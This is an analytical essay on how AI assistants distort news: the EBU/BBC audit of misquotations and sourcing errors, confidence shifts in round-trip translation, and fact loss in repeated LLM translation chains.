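By these definitions, the Poilievre quotation is closest to a fabrication, although he had spoken on the subject. Perplexity, an AI search service, made a milder error when the BBC asked it why Birmingham's refuse collectors were on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" without compensation. In the BBC article it cited, she complained of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity had put a paraphrase in quotation marks. The paraphrase keeps most of her meaning, but "savage" is much angrier than "drastic", and compensation is only one way to mitigate a pay cut.

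An AI assistant may extend a partial quotation to include a reporter's own words. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called American tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had written that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only the one word, and Radio-Canada's evaluator thought this was probably the source of the mistake.

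### What the EBU and the BBC measured

The toolkit accompanies the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). For this study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages. The broadcasters used the free versions, reasoning that most people do, and collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old.

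Every broadcaster asked the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added questions of their own. In total, 271 journalists graded 3,062 answers without being told which assistant had written them. The main results cover only the 2,709 answers to core questions.

The journalists graded each answer on its accuracy, sourcing and context, and on whether it separated opinion from fact. They also checked for editorializing, which means adding a value judgement that the cited source doesn't contain. They could rate each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or answer "don't know".

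They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. The most common significant issue was sourcing, in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant issue with the quotation.

The table gives the percentage of each assistant's answers with a significant issue. The "facts" column leaves out errors in quotations, and the last column covers only answers that contained a quotation.

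| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 23 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 10 | 11 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 11 |

Gemini did far worse than the others overall, almost entirely because of its sourcing, though it had the fewest significant factual errors. Copilot had the best record on quotations and the worst on context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot's short answers probably explained the lack of context.

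### How opinions and sources changed

When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot wrote that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, whose opinion Copilot presented as fact.

In another answer, Copilot credited an expert's claim to the broadcaster that had reported it. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked about the Los Angeles fires, Copilot replied that "an analysis by ZDFheute", ZDF's news service, had found that climate change significantly increased the risk. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. A reader who wanted to see the evidence would look for a ZDF analysis instead of Barnes's work.

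An attribution can also become vaguer each time a claim is repeated. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it answered, in part, that the gesture was one of his appeals to white supremacists, antisemites and conspiracy theorists. Gemini attributed this to a Wikipedia page that "references sources", but gave no link. The Wikipedia page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A reader of Gemini's answer would not know that Wikipedia had cited *Le Monde*.

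The same answer quoted a satirical Radio France segment as though it were serious, and misquoted it. The broadcaster's transcript has "c'était pas un « coucou nazi »", and *coucou* is a casual way to say hi. Gemini changed the tense and added "non, non". The EBU then translated Gemini's version once as "Nazi hello" and once as "Nazi salute". Someone who read only the second translation would think the speaker had denied the salute, when she seems to have been joking about it.

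AI assistants also changed the uncertainty in expert claims. Soon after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the US Geological Survey's forecast model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE was that the Survey had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000", which leaves out the probability. Perplexity's answer to the Italian broadcaster Rai included the full range and added that officials had not confirmed the figures. That caveat doesn't suit a forecast, because an unconfirmed death toll is normally a count that nobody has verified, and the Survey hadn't counted anyone.

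The study can't show how often answers lost or gained a hedge, because the journalists did not grade expressed certainty separately. The toolkit treats a missing statement of uncertainty as a problem of context and lists "over-confident tone" under general issues. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study.

### How far to trust the 45%

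An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and the other grades used a similar standard. For sourcing, however, the EBU also counted every answer without a link to a specific page, so the 45% could include answers that were completely true. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini's answer included a remark that such a well-known fact didn't need a link to a recent NOS article. Gemini gave no link in 42% of its answers.

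Without Gemini's results, the overall rate falls from 45% to about 34%, and the rate for sourcing falls from 31% to 18%.

The way the broadcasters worded their questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible." In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. For example, Gemini wrote "according to CBC News" in an answer with five links, none of them to CBC. The EBU suspects that Gemini was naming the requested broadcaster without using it as a source. Ordinary users rarely ask for a particular broadcaster, and the study doesn't show how often Gemini would make such claims without that instruction.

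In other respects the test was fair to the assistants, or even favoured them. The organisers started from common audience searches and kept the questions that the most broadcasters had covered, without considering how hard they were. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites lifted the blocks. The organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, so few were about stories that were still developing, which are difficult for assistants.

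But 30 questions are a small sample of what people ask about the news, and the 2,709 answers include roughly 90 to each. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of questions could have raised or lowered the overall rate substantially.

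The graders also had an interest in the result, because they worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using. At least one of those organisations, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. But the graders were best placed to notice when an assistant had distorted their own reporting. Project teams reviewed every significant issue, which should have removed unfounded complaints but wouldn't have found problems that the graders missed. The EBU doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer, and Wührl and colleagues found that even qualified raters can disagree a great deal about scientific claims.

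The biggest omission is a human comparison. Nobody asked journalists to write short answers to the same questions and then had other journalists grade them blind alongside the assistants' answers. Without that, readers can't tell from the 45% whether an assistant distorts the news more than a hurried reporter would. The EBU and the BBC accept that all news organisations make errors like these, but point out that newsrooms have ways to correct them. This is a fair point even after the Poilievre case, because the *Times* did publish a correction, though it took 16 days, and a person who gets a false quotation from a chatbot will probably never receive one.

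A later test did compare chatbots with search engines, though not with people. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested them on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse. Repeating propaganda is a different failure from misattributing a quotation, but the test shows why a comparison is useful, since a chatbot with a high error rate may still be more accurate than what the reader would have used instead.

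### Differences between languages

The 22 broadcasters produced 23 sets of grades, because Finland's Yle graded answers in both Finnish and Swedish. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the sets. With about 120 answers in each set, a rate of 45% could easily shift by nine percentage points by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a range this wide.

Language is only one possible explanation, and the EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare languages. Each set had different graders and a different broadcaster's website for the assistants to search. A high rate could come from a strict newsroom or from an assistant that was bad at the language. Comparing ARD, ZDF and SRF, which all graded answers in German, would give some idea of how much the newsroom affects the rate, but the EBU published only the lowest and highest rates.

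Answers in English were more likely than answers overall to include at least one link. This result doesn't depend on the graders' judgement, because a computer can count links. The EBU suggests that English dominates the models' training data, which may make English pages easier for assistants to find.

The Georgian broadcaster GPB reported that most answers to its questions relied on English-language summaries, even though it had asked the assistants to use its own site. The assistants presumably translated these summaries, and a Georgian reader would need to know English to check the answers. Deutsche Welle had the opposite problem when Copilot supported an English answer with a five-year-old German documentary.

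The EBU also wonders whether the language or location of a question changes the facts in the answer. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Trump was starting a trade war, the answer named Canada and Mexico as the main targets. When Belgium's VRT asked Perplexity in Dutch, the answer named the European Union. But the two tests used different assistants, and their instructions named different broadcasters, so this pair can't isolate the effect of language.

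### Where the rates stand in 2026

The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. When it called for rules on AI and news at a UN event in Geneva in July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. Meanwhile, the share of people using chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in the Reuters Institute's annual surveys.

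The only direct evidence of a trend comes from comparing the mid-2025 results with a similar test the BBC ran on its own in December 2024. Significant issues appeared in 51% of answers in the earlier test and in 37% of the BBC's share of answers in the later one. Failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, while accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. Two changes in method complicate the comparison. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which may hide some of the improvement. The second round also had fewer developing stories, which may exaggerate it.

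We can't infer much from these rates about the much stronger models of late 2026. But the Poilievre case shows that at least one tool in use that April could still present its own sentence as a quotation. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that newer audits found chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

Newer tests also count different things. *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI answers about the news, uses a language model to help score the quality of the sources an answer cites, and leaves answers without sources unscored. The EBU counted those answers as significant failures, so an assistant that gave links only when it had an excellent source could do very well on the *NewsBench* measure and badly on the EBU's.

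*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which tested chatbots on questions from each day's news, mixes up the two BBC figures. It credits the international study with finding significant issues in 51% of answers about BBC content, but that result came from the BBC's first round.

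## Translating "probably" through 17 languages and back

The EBU's journalists did not grade how certain each answer sounded, and if an assistant dropped a hedge, it could have done so while searching, translating or summarizing. In a round trip, a program translates an English sentence into another language, called the pivot, and then back into English. This isolates the effect of translation, and the same reader or scoring program can compare the two English versions.

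*CONFI-Lingual* (Chechelnitsky, Lakshmy et al., 2025) examined 3,570 round-trip translations of English expressions of confidence. The results sounded more confident than the originals somewhat more often than they sounded less confident, and a standard measure of translation quality did not detect the shift.

### How the researchers scored a sentence

The researchers began with phrases that introduce an answer, such as "It's likely that the answer is". A language model completed each phrase with a fun fact. Its instructions included the example "I'm not sure, maybe it's the case that honey actually never spoils." OpenAI's GPT-4o then translated the sentences into 17 languages, from Arabic and Portuguese to Quechua and Scottish Gaelic, and back, for 210 round trips per language. The prompts asked only for a translation and did not mention certainty, which is probably how most people use such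 a model.

To score the sentences, the researchers used data from an earlier study led by one of them, Kaitlyn Zhou, on what percentage of people would accept an AI's answer if it contained a given phrase. They trained a regression model, which learns to predict a number, on 80% of this data and tested it on the rest, which contained only phrases that were not in the training data. Its predictions correlated closely with people's actual reliance (0.907, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The score measures how much readers would rely on a sentence. This is close to expressed certainty, but people might also trust a phrase because it sounds friendly or well informed.

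The paper defines the change in confidence as ΔC = C(S) − C(B), where C(S) is the score of the source sentence and C(B) is the score of the back-translation. The researchers describe positive values as increases in confidence, but this formula gives a negative value when confidence increases. For example, if a sentence with "probably" scores 0.5 and comes back with "certainly", scoring 0.8, ΔC is −0.3. Either the formula or the description has the sign reversed.

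The main result would reverse if the researchers had used the printed formula and counted positive values as increases. A misprint seems more likely, because the researchers correctly call the paper's example a decrease. In that example, "I'm pretty certain it's" went through Kannada and came back as "it may be surprising that".

### More increases than decreases

The researchers counted a change in confidence only if it was larger than 0.0321, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the change scores. By that threshold, 74.6% of the sentences kept their level of confidence, 15.2% became more confident and 10.2% became less confident, so about six in ten of the counted changes were increases.

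The 74.6% is weak evidence that GPT-4o left most sentences unchanged, because the threshold was calculated from the same data. In a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of zero, however wide the distribution is. If GPT-4o had distorted every sentence twice as much, the threshold would also have doubled, and 74.6% of sentences would still have counted as "unchanged". The gap between 15.2% and 10.2% is more informative.

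A statistical test indicated that the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test assumes that the round trips are independent. The same 210 sentences apparently went through all 17 languages, so a single odd sentence could have produced up to 17 increases.

The researchers also tested each language separately, with its own threshold. Ten showed a significant tendency towards more confidence, while Mandarin, Japanese, Telugu, Kazakh, Indonesian, Quechua and Nepali did not. The ten included seven of the eight languages in English's family, Indo-European, but only three of the nine outside it (Arabic, Finnish and Kannada). This pattern is the opposite of the paper's conclusion that increases are more likely in languages that are less like English.

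Even this pattern is uncertain. With 210 sentences, a language that exactly matched the overall percentages would have had about 32 increases and 21 decreases, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Some of the seven languages may have had the same upward tendency as the rest but too few sentences to show it.

### What the round trip hides

A round trip can't show which of the two translations caused a change. If "it's likely" went into Greek and came back as "it's certain", GPT-4o could have made the mistake on the way into Greek, which would have misled a Greek reader, or on the way back, after giving that reader an accurate sentence. The score is the same in both cases. Two mistakes can also cancel out, so that a hedge missing from the Greek reappears in the English and the round trip looks perfect. Somebody would have to rate the Greek itself to find out whether it was accurate.

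The choice of phrases could also explain some of the upward tendency. Random mistakes can hardly make "I'm 100% certain" more confident or "I'm not sure, maybe" less confident. If the researchers started with more doubtful phrases than confident ones, random mistakes alone would produce more increases than decreases. Breaking down the changes by starting score would have tested this, but the researchers did not do this.

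The scoring program is another weak point. On the test phrases, its scores differed from the true values by 0.314 on average. If that figure is on the same scale as the 0.0321 threshold, which is unclear from the paper, the average error was nearly ten times the smallest change that counted. Much of the error, but not all, should cancel when the program scores two similar sentences. The program also scores the whole sentence, including the fun fact, so a new wording for "berries" could affect the score even if the hedge stayed the same. A comparison group of English paraphrases, or of sentences with no hedge, would have shown how much the score changes for such reasons.

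Belem and colleagues had a model judge compare each pair of texts side by side, because scoring them separately can miss subtle differences. When they tried older scoring programs on pairs with planted changes in certainty, the programs gave nearly everything a high score, with little difference between "fairly sure" and "very sure". The program in *CONFI-Lingual* is of a different type from the ones they rejected, but it also scores one sentence at a time.

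The sentences are also much simpler than an expert's. Most put a stock phrase next to a piece of trivia, and none of the phrases attributed the fact to anybody else. A scientist is more likely to write something like "these data are compatible with a modest benefit in older patients", where "compatible", "modest" and "older" all limit the claim and a translator could lose any of them.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is several generations old. No study appears to have repeated the round trips with a newer model. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite text within English, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, so the tendency may well persist, though that experiment didn't test translation.

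### Why a good quality score doesn't protect the hedge

The researchers also checked whether the translations that changed confidence were simply bad translations. They used CometKiwi, a program that reads a sentence and its translation and predicts how highly people would rate the translation. Unlike many older measures, it doesn't need a human translation for comparison, so it is popular for checking thousands of translations when no translator is available.

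In the six languages the researchers examined, the CometKiwi score had almost no relationship to the change in confidence, with correlations from −0.060 to 0.079. Correlations with the size of the change, ignoring its direction, ranged from 0.015 to 0.115. None of these was statistically significant, but all six were positive, so translations with better scores had, if anything, slightly larger changes.

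This doesn't prove that CometKiwi is insensitive to hedges. The researchers used it to score only the translation out of English, but the change in confidence covers both directions, so a hedge lost on the way back could not have affected the score. Noise in either measure would also push the correlation towards zero.

A more direct test suggests that hedges do affect CometKiwi's scores, but only slightly. In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) took English sentences with correct Greek translations and made a copy of each translation with one planted error. CometKiwi gave the correct version a higher score in 94.49% of the 1,850 pairs. When the error changed the modality, expressed by words like "may" and "must", the correct version scored higher 98% of the time. But the average difference in score was only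 0.0366, compared with 0.1051 when the error added or removed a "not".

A difference of 0.0366 is enough to choose between two translations that are otherwise identical, but in practice someone checking a translation has only one version and wants to know whether its score is high enough. *PISA-Bench* (2025), a multilingual test for AI models that work with images and text, used a later version of CometKiwi this way and treated scores mostly above 0.7 as a sign of good overall quality. If losing a "may" lowered the score by about as much there, a translation that would have scored 0.80 would score about 0.76, which is still above 0.7.

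Another common check has the same weakness. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), a study of bias in language models, used GPT-4o to translate 1,200 English prompts into six languages. The researchers then had GPT-4o translate a sample back and used another program to measure how similar the results were to the originals. The median similarity was 0.955 out of 1, which they took to indicate "strong semantic preservation". That may have been good enough for prompts about stereotypes, but such programs compare sentences as lists of numbers, and two sentences that differ only in "may" and "does" will usually have very similar lists. Kalogeros and colleagues tested five of these programs on their Greek pairs, and the best one preferred the correct translation 89.30% of the time, less often than CometKiwi did. The programs did better than CometKiwi on wrong numbers and dates, so anyone relying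 on automatic checks has a reason to use both.

A quality score can penalize a careful translation. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), CometKiwi scored Google Translate highest and the official human translation lowest, but people ranked the translations differently. The researchers suspect that the official version scored lower because it added a few explanations for international readers. A translation that adds "reportedly" to convey hearsay that the original expressed with a verb ending could lose marks for the same reason.

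A translation can express fewer shades of doubt than the original even when no single sentence looks wrong. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, compared human translations of Russian presidential press conferences and three classic Russian novels with Google Translate's. They counted the different words each version used for knowledge, belief and doubt. Human translators used slightly more variety than the Russian originals because they chose synonyms to suit the context. Google Translate used less because it kept choosing the most common translation. Standard measures of similarity did not detect this loss of variety.

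If three Russian words for different degrees of doubt all become "probably", the strongest claim gets weaker and the weakest gets stronger, so a smaller vocabulary doesn't make a text more or less certain overall. Something like this may partly explain why the changes in *CONFI-Lingual* went in both directions.

### Whether hearsay survives

The evidential meaning that *Omnilingual MT* tracked survived two translations as often as one, at a rate of 80% in texts that began in Russian and 100% in texts that began in Spanish. One example is a Spanish sentence about rumours that the band La Oreja de Van Gogh might break up. The English and Russian translations keep both the rumours and the "might".

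However, these figures do not measure unaided machine translation and are better evidence of what skilled people can preserve with a machine's help. The linguists who wrote the paragraphs translated them into English themselves. Software then translated the English into the other language, and professional translators corrected the result. The translators also had notes about the context, and adapted them by adding information that the new language would otherwise lose.

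The paragraphs were also relatively easy to translate because neither Russian nor Spanish has a dedicated verb ending for hearsay. The writers marked hearsay with separate words, such as "rumours", which a translator can carry over. The study also gives percentages without the number of cases, so 80% could mean four out of five.

Turkish is harder because a translator has to choose between the plain past ending, -di, and the hearsay ending, -miş. In the fill-in-the-blank test by Karakaş and Şimşek, people who used one of these endings chose -miş 48% of the time for weak sources and 32% for trusted ones. Gemma 3 27B, which gave the most usable answers of the ten models tested, wrote almost everything in the plain past, using -miş only 11% of the time for weak sources and 1.5% for trusted ones.

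Gemma did better when the researchers offered it the two endings as options A and B. It chose -miş 34% of the time for weak sources and 21% for trusted ones, so it may have learned some of the distinction without using it in its own writing. Most of the other models' choices barely changed with the source. One model chose -di, the plain past, at least 98% of the time for both kinds of source, and another never chose it. Because -di was always option A, a model that tended to answer "A" would have seemed to favor -di. After a correction for testing many models, the source had no significant effect on any model's choices.

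Every sentence in this task named its source with a phrase such as "according to the lady next door", so the plain past didn't remove the attribution. In a translation, the plain past might remove it. For example, if "has reportedly resigned" is translated into the Turkish plain past with no other word for "reportedly", a rumour becomes a statement of fact. Nobody has yet shown how often current models do this, because the benchmark didn't include translation.

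In Japanese, a speaker normally can't state another person's feelings as plain fact, so translating "My mother is cold" requires adding a marker that means something like "seems to be". *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (2025) reports a test in which two models translated four such sentences, about being cold, embarrassed, lonely and in pain. Llama 3, released in 2024, very rarely used the marker, and most of its translations were ungrammatical. Weblab used it fairly often.

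Round-trip scores can also be misleading. A correct Japanese translation of "My mother is cold" could come back as "My mother seems to be cold". A scoring program would record a loss of confidence, although the speaker had expressed no doubt and the translator had followed a requirement of Japanese grammar.

### The same hedge, read differently

Even when a translation keeps a hedge, it can affect readers differently than the original did. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) studies how models use expressions of certainty and how people respond to them.

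The researchers first had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions three times in each of five languages, with an expression of certainty or doubt in every answer. Paid raters who reported advanced proficiency in the language then sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak, compared with about 4% in English. Strong expressions made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These differences broadly match what linguists have found in human writing, so the model had apparently learned how speakers of each language tend to express certainty.

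Because GPT-4o hedged so much in Japanese, Japanese readers might be less likely to trust its mistakes. To test this, the researchers recruited 45 people fluent in English and Japanese, 45 fluent in English and French, and 45 fluent in English and German. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", in English and 30 in their other language. They saw only the beginning of an AI's answer to each question, such as "I think it's...", and had to decide whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Because each person did the task in both languages, a generally trusting participant would not distort the comparison.

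The Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English whenever its answer contained an expression of certainty or doubt, even a weak one. They discounted the hedges, plausibly because hedging is so common in Japanese that "I think" is a poor guide to how sure the speaker is. French and German speakers responded to weak and moderate expressions much as they did in English.

The researchers also estimated how often readers would accept a strongly worded wrong answer from GPT-4o. They multiplied the percentage of its strongly worded answers that were wrong by the percentage of strongly worded answers that people relied on.

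| Language | Strong answers that were wrong (%) | Strong answers people relied on (%) | Estimated risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3 | 66.3 | 7.5 |
| French | 16.0 | 54.5 | 8.7 |
| German | 15.4 | 61.9 | 9.6 |
| Japanese | 14.9 | 78.9 | 11.7 |

The risk in Japanese is nearly 1.6 times the risk in English. But the estimate covers only answers with a strong expression, which GPT-4o used less often in Japanese, so Japanese readers won't necessarily accept 1.6 times as many wrong answers overall.

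The experiment also doesn't quite test translated hedges. The researchers describe the English expressions as translations of the Japanese ones, but their stated method was to pick expressions from the model's answers in each language and match them by strength. A "weak" Japanese expression might therefore have been a little stronger than a "weak" English one. Giving people a Japanese hedge and its closest English translation would show more clearly what happens to an expert's "probably" in translation.

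### How sure is "probably"?

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied in more detail how readers interpret hedges. They had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of certainty in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Ten native speakers of each language read 80 answers and gave a lowest and a highest estimate of how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was to be right.

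"Probably" doesn't mean exactly 70%, so a range represents it better than a single number. The average English range ran from 39% to 61%, and the average width was between 22 and 29 percentage points in every language. If one reader's range for a hedge is that wide, it is hard to call a translation wrong for shifting it by three points, though one that turns "possibly" into "certainly" is still wrong.

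The ratings differed significantly between languages at all four levels, most of all at the two extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings than the others to the least certain answers. Japanese speakers gave lower ratings than everyone else to the most certain ones.

This need not contradict Rathi and colleagues, whose Japanese participants relied more on the AI at every level, because the two studies asked different questions. A reader may think a speaker sounds only fairly sure and still rely on her, especially if modest wording is normal in that language. A translator might therefore choose one phrase to preserve how sure the expert sounds and another to keep readers' trust in the claim the same.

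The difference may also come from the sentences rather than the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote separate answers in each language, and native speakers did not check all of them before the rating began. If its "high certainty" sentences were more cautious in Japanese, careful readers would have rated them lower. To check the answers in languages other than English and Italian, Terranova and colleagues first translated them back into English, which is risky because translation can change a hedge.

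They also excluded people who gave very low ratings to highly certain answers or very high ratings to doubtful ones. This removes careless participants, but it could also remove people who read hedges unusually. The final ratings came from only seven people in Hindi and eight in Chinese, so the differences between languages are better established than the exact figure for any one language.

The same study tested how well 23 open models judged their own answers. The models' confidence matched their accuracy better in English than in any other language, although the difference from French was not significant. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the leading commercial systems may do better.

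A translation should preserve the speaker's confidence in a claim, regardless of the model's own. If a speaker says that honey definitely never spoils, the translation should keep "definitely" even if the model's confidence in the claim is low, and if she says "probably", it should keep "probably" even if the model's confidence is high.

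## Repeated translation by language models

A round trip involves two relays, but a news story can go through many more. A news agency might translate a French speech into English, a Japanese site might translate the agency's story, and an AI assistant might then summarize the Japanese article for a reader in Brazil. Researchers use transmission chains to study what happens to a claim along the way. In these experiments, each output becomes the next input, as in the game of telephone.

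The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932, using human participants. It suits the study of translated news because each participant sees only the previous version, just as the Japanese translator probably has the agency's story but no recording of the speech. Researchers can also keep every version and find where a claim changed, which is rarely possible with real news.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate an English text into one or more other languages and back, in chains of 100 rounds. Each new round began with the English version from the previous round. Some chains lost accuracy slowly and others collapsed within ten rounds, depending on the languages, models and settings.

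### How the experiment worked

The source texts came from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles from 2024. The researchers took 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each collection and used three setups.

| Setup | Pivot languages | Models | Translations per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one pivot | French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai | Llama or Mistral | 2 |
| Two models, one pivot | French or Thai | Llama or Mistral, chosen at random for each translation | 2 |
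| Several models and pivots | French and Thai, or those two plus Chinese and German | Llama and Mistral, with Gemma added in one version | 3 or 5 |

The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and Google's Gemma 2 9B. All three are small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

The researchers measured changes in wording and meaning with five standard programs that compare each English version with the original. Most count shared words or letters, and one, BERTScore, compares meaning. To check facts, they used FActScore, which splits a text into short statements and has a model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each one against the original. The score is the share of statements that the original supports. It covers only statements in the new version, so omissions don't directly lower it, and a translation could lose a whole paragraph and still score well.

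### How a lorry driver became a bus

In the paper's main example, Llama translated a sentence from a news article into Thai and back. The table tracks the number 50,000, which appears in every published version.

| Round | Who | What the 50,000 is | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver | The value, in pounds, of a car he wrecked | His load of slabs fell off on a bend |
| 2 | A lorry driver | The most, in pounds, that the damaged car was worth | One stone slab fell off on a bend |
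| 10 | A bus | A fine, in dollars | A large rock fell off the bus and forced cars off the road |
| 50 | A bus | Compensation, in dollars | A large rock hit the bus in a city, causing an explosion |
| 100 | A small car | Compensation, in dollars | A large rock hit the car, causing an accident and an explosion |

By round two, after only four translations, the car was damaged instead of written off, and the words "up to" had made its value less certain. By round ten, the sentence no longer mentioned the driver, and it gave the car's value as the amount of the fine, which the original sentence didn't state. By round 50, the party at fault had become the victim. The published versions skip many rounds, so they don't show which translation made each change.

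Every version is fluent English and reads like news. A check for the article's figures alone would find 50,000 in all of them. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) reports signs of the same problem when a small model repeatedly passed on project instructions. Names and numbers sometimes survived, but the links between them, such as who was responsible for what, did not.

### Which pivot languages lost most

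Mohamed and colleagues calculated how fast the factual score fell on average. These are their results for news articles, where a higher number means the score fell faster.

| Pivot language | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

The rates are useful for ranking languages, but the loss per round can't stay constant, because at 0.038 a round, a perfect score of 1 would fall to zero by round 27. The standard errors are about half as large as the rates, so small differences, such as the one between French and German, mean little.

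The researchers had predicted that languages similar to English in vocabulary, script and grammar would preserve facts best. The results fit this prediction, but the researchers suggest that the underlying cause is how much of each language was in the models' training data. The six languages tested make these explanations hard to separate, because French, German and Dutch are both similar to English and common in training data. Script alone can't explain the results, because Mistral lost facts faster through Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet, than through Chinese in all three collections.

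A study of newer models suggests that training data matters more than a language's distance from English. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models translate 200 texts through four languages in a row and then back into English. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a pass rate of 98% on texts that went through Romanian, Hungarian, German and Polish, and 95% on those that went through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, so distance from English made little difference. But its average pass rate fell to 59% on two chains that included Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani, for which much less text is available. The next-best model averaged 32% on those two chains.

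Another Google model, Gemma 4 31B, had a pass rate of 92.5% on texts translated through Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Tagalog, but only 61.5% on those translated through Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish and Lithuanian, even though Icelandic and Swedish are related to English and Thai was the worst pivot language in the earlier experiment. A single weak language could cause most of the loss in a chain, so these results don't show how individual languages rank.

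A model judge deducted one point for a minor error, five for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a translation needed 80 points to pass. If scores started at 100, as is usual, a translation could pass with four major errors, such as mistranslations that changed the text's meaning.

### Mixing languages and models

When Llama and Mistral translated in the same chain, the result was close to that of Mistral, the weaker model, alone. With Thai as the pivot language, the combined chain lost facts at a rate of 0.035, compared with 0.038 for Mistral alone and 0.018 for Llama alone. With French, the combined chain and Mistral alone both had a rate of 0.007. Llama had only Mistral's output to translate, so it could not recover a fact that Mistral had already lost.

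Translation chains with several intermediate languages quickly lost most of their factual accuracy. With French and Thai, the factual score was 0.063 by the tenth round, so the original supported only about 6% of the statements in the new version. Adding Chinese and German lowered the score to 0.054, while adding the model Gemma to the French and Thai chain raised it from 0.063 to 0.075. By round 100, the scores for all three chains had fallen to 0.04.

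Mohamed and colleagues conclude that extra languages speed up the loss, probably because they make the chain longer. Length alone may explain the faster loss. A round with four pivot languages contains five translations and a round with two contains three, so after ten rounds the first chain had gone through 50 translations and the second 30. A fair test of whether the number of languages itself matters would compare the chains after the same number of translations.

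### Temperature and prompts

Temperature controls how often a model chooses a word other than the most likely next one. The researchers ran Llama's French translation chain on 30 news articles at five temperatures. Near zero, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, but at 1.0, the highest of the five, it kept falling.

One article reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish football associations because people booed the national anthems before a match. After 100 rounds at the lowest temperature, the text still included this reason. At 0.5, the booing had become an insult to the anthems. At 0.75, the anthems themselves were "deemed offensive", which moves the blame from the crowd to the songs. At 1.0, the text mentioned only "incidents".

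A chain can also become stable after an error has entered it. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* that a model that always chooses the most likely word gives nearly the same output whenever it gets the same input. Once a sentence recurs, the chain therefore starts to repeat. In one of their rephrasing chains, a model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

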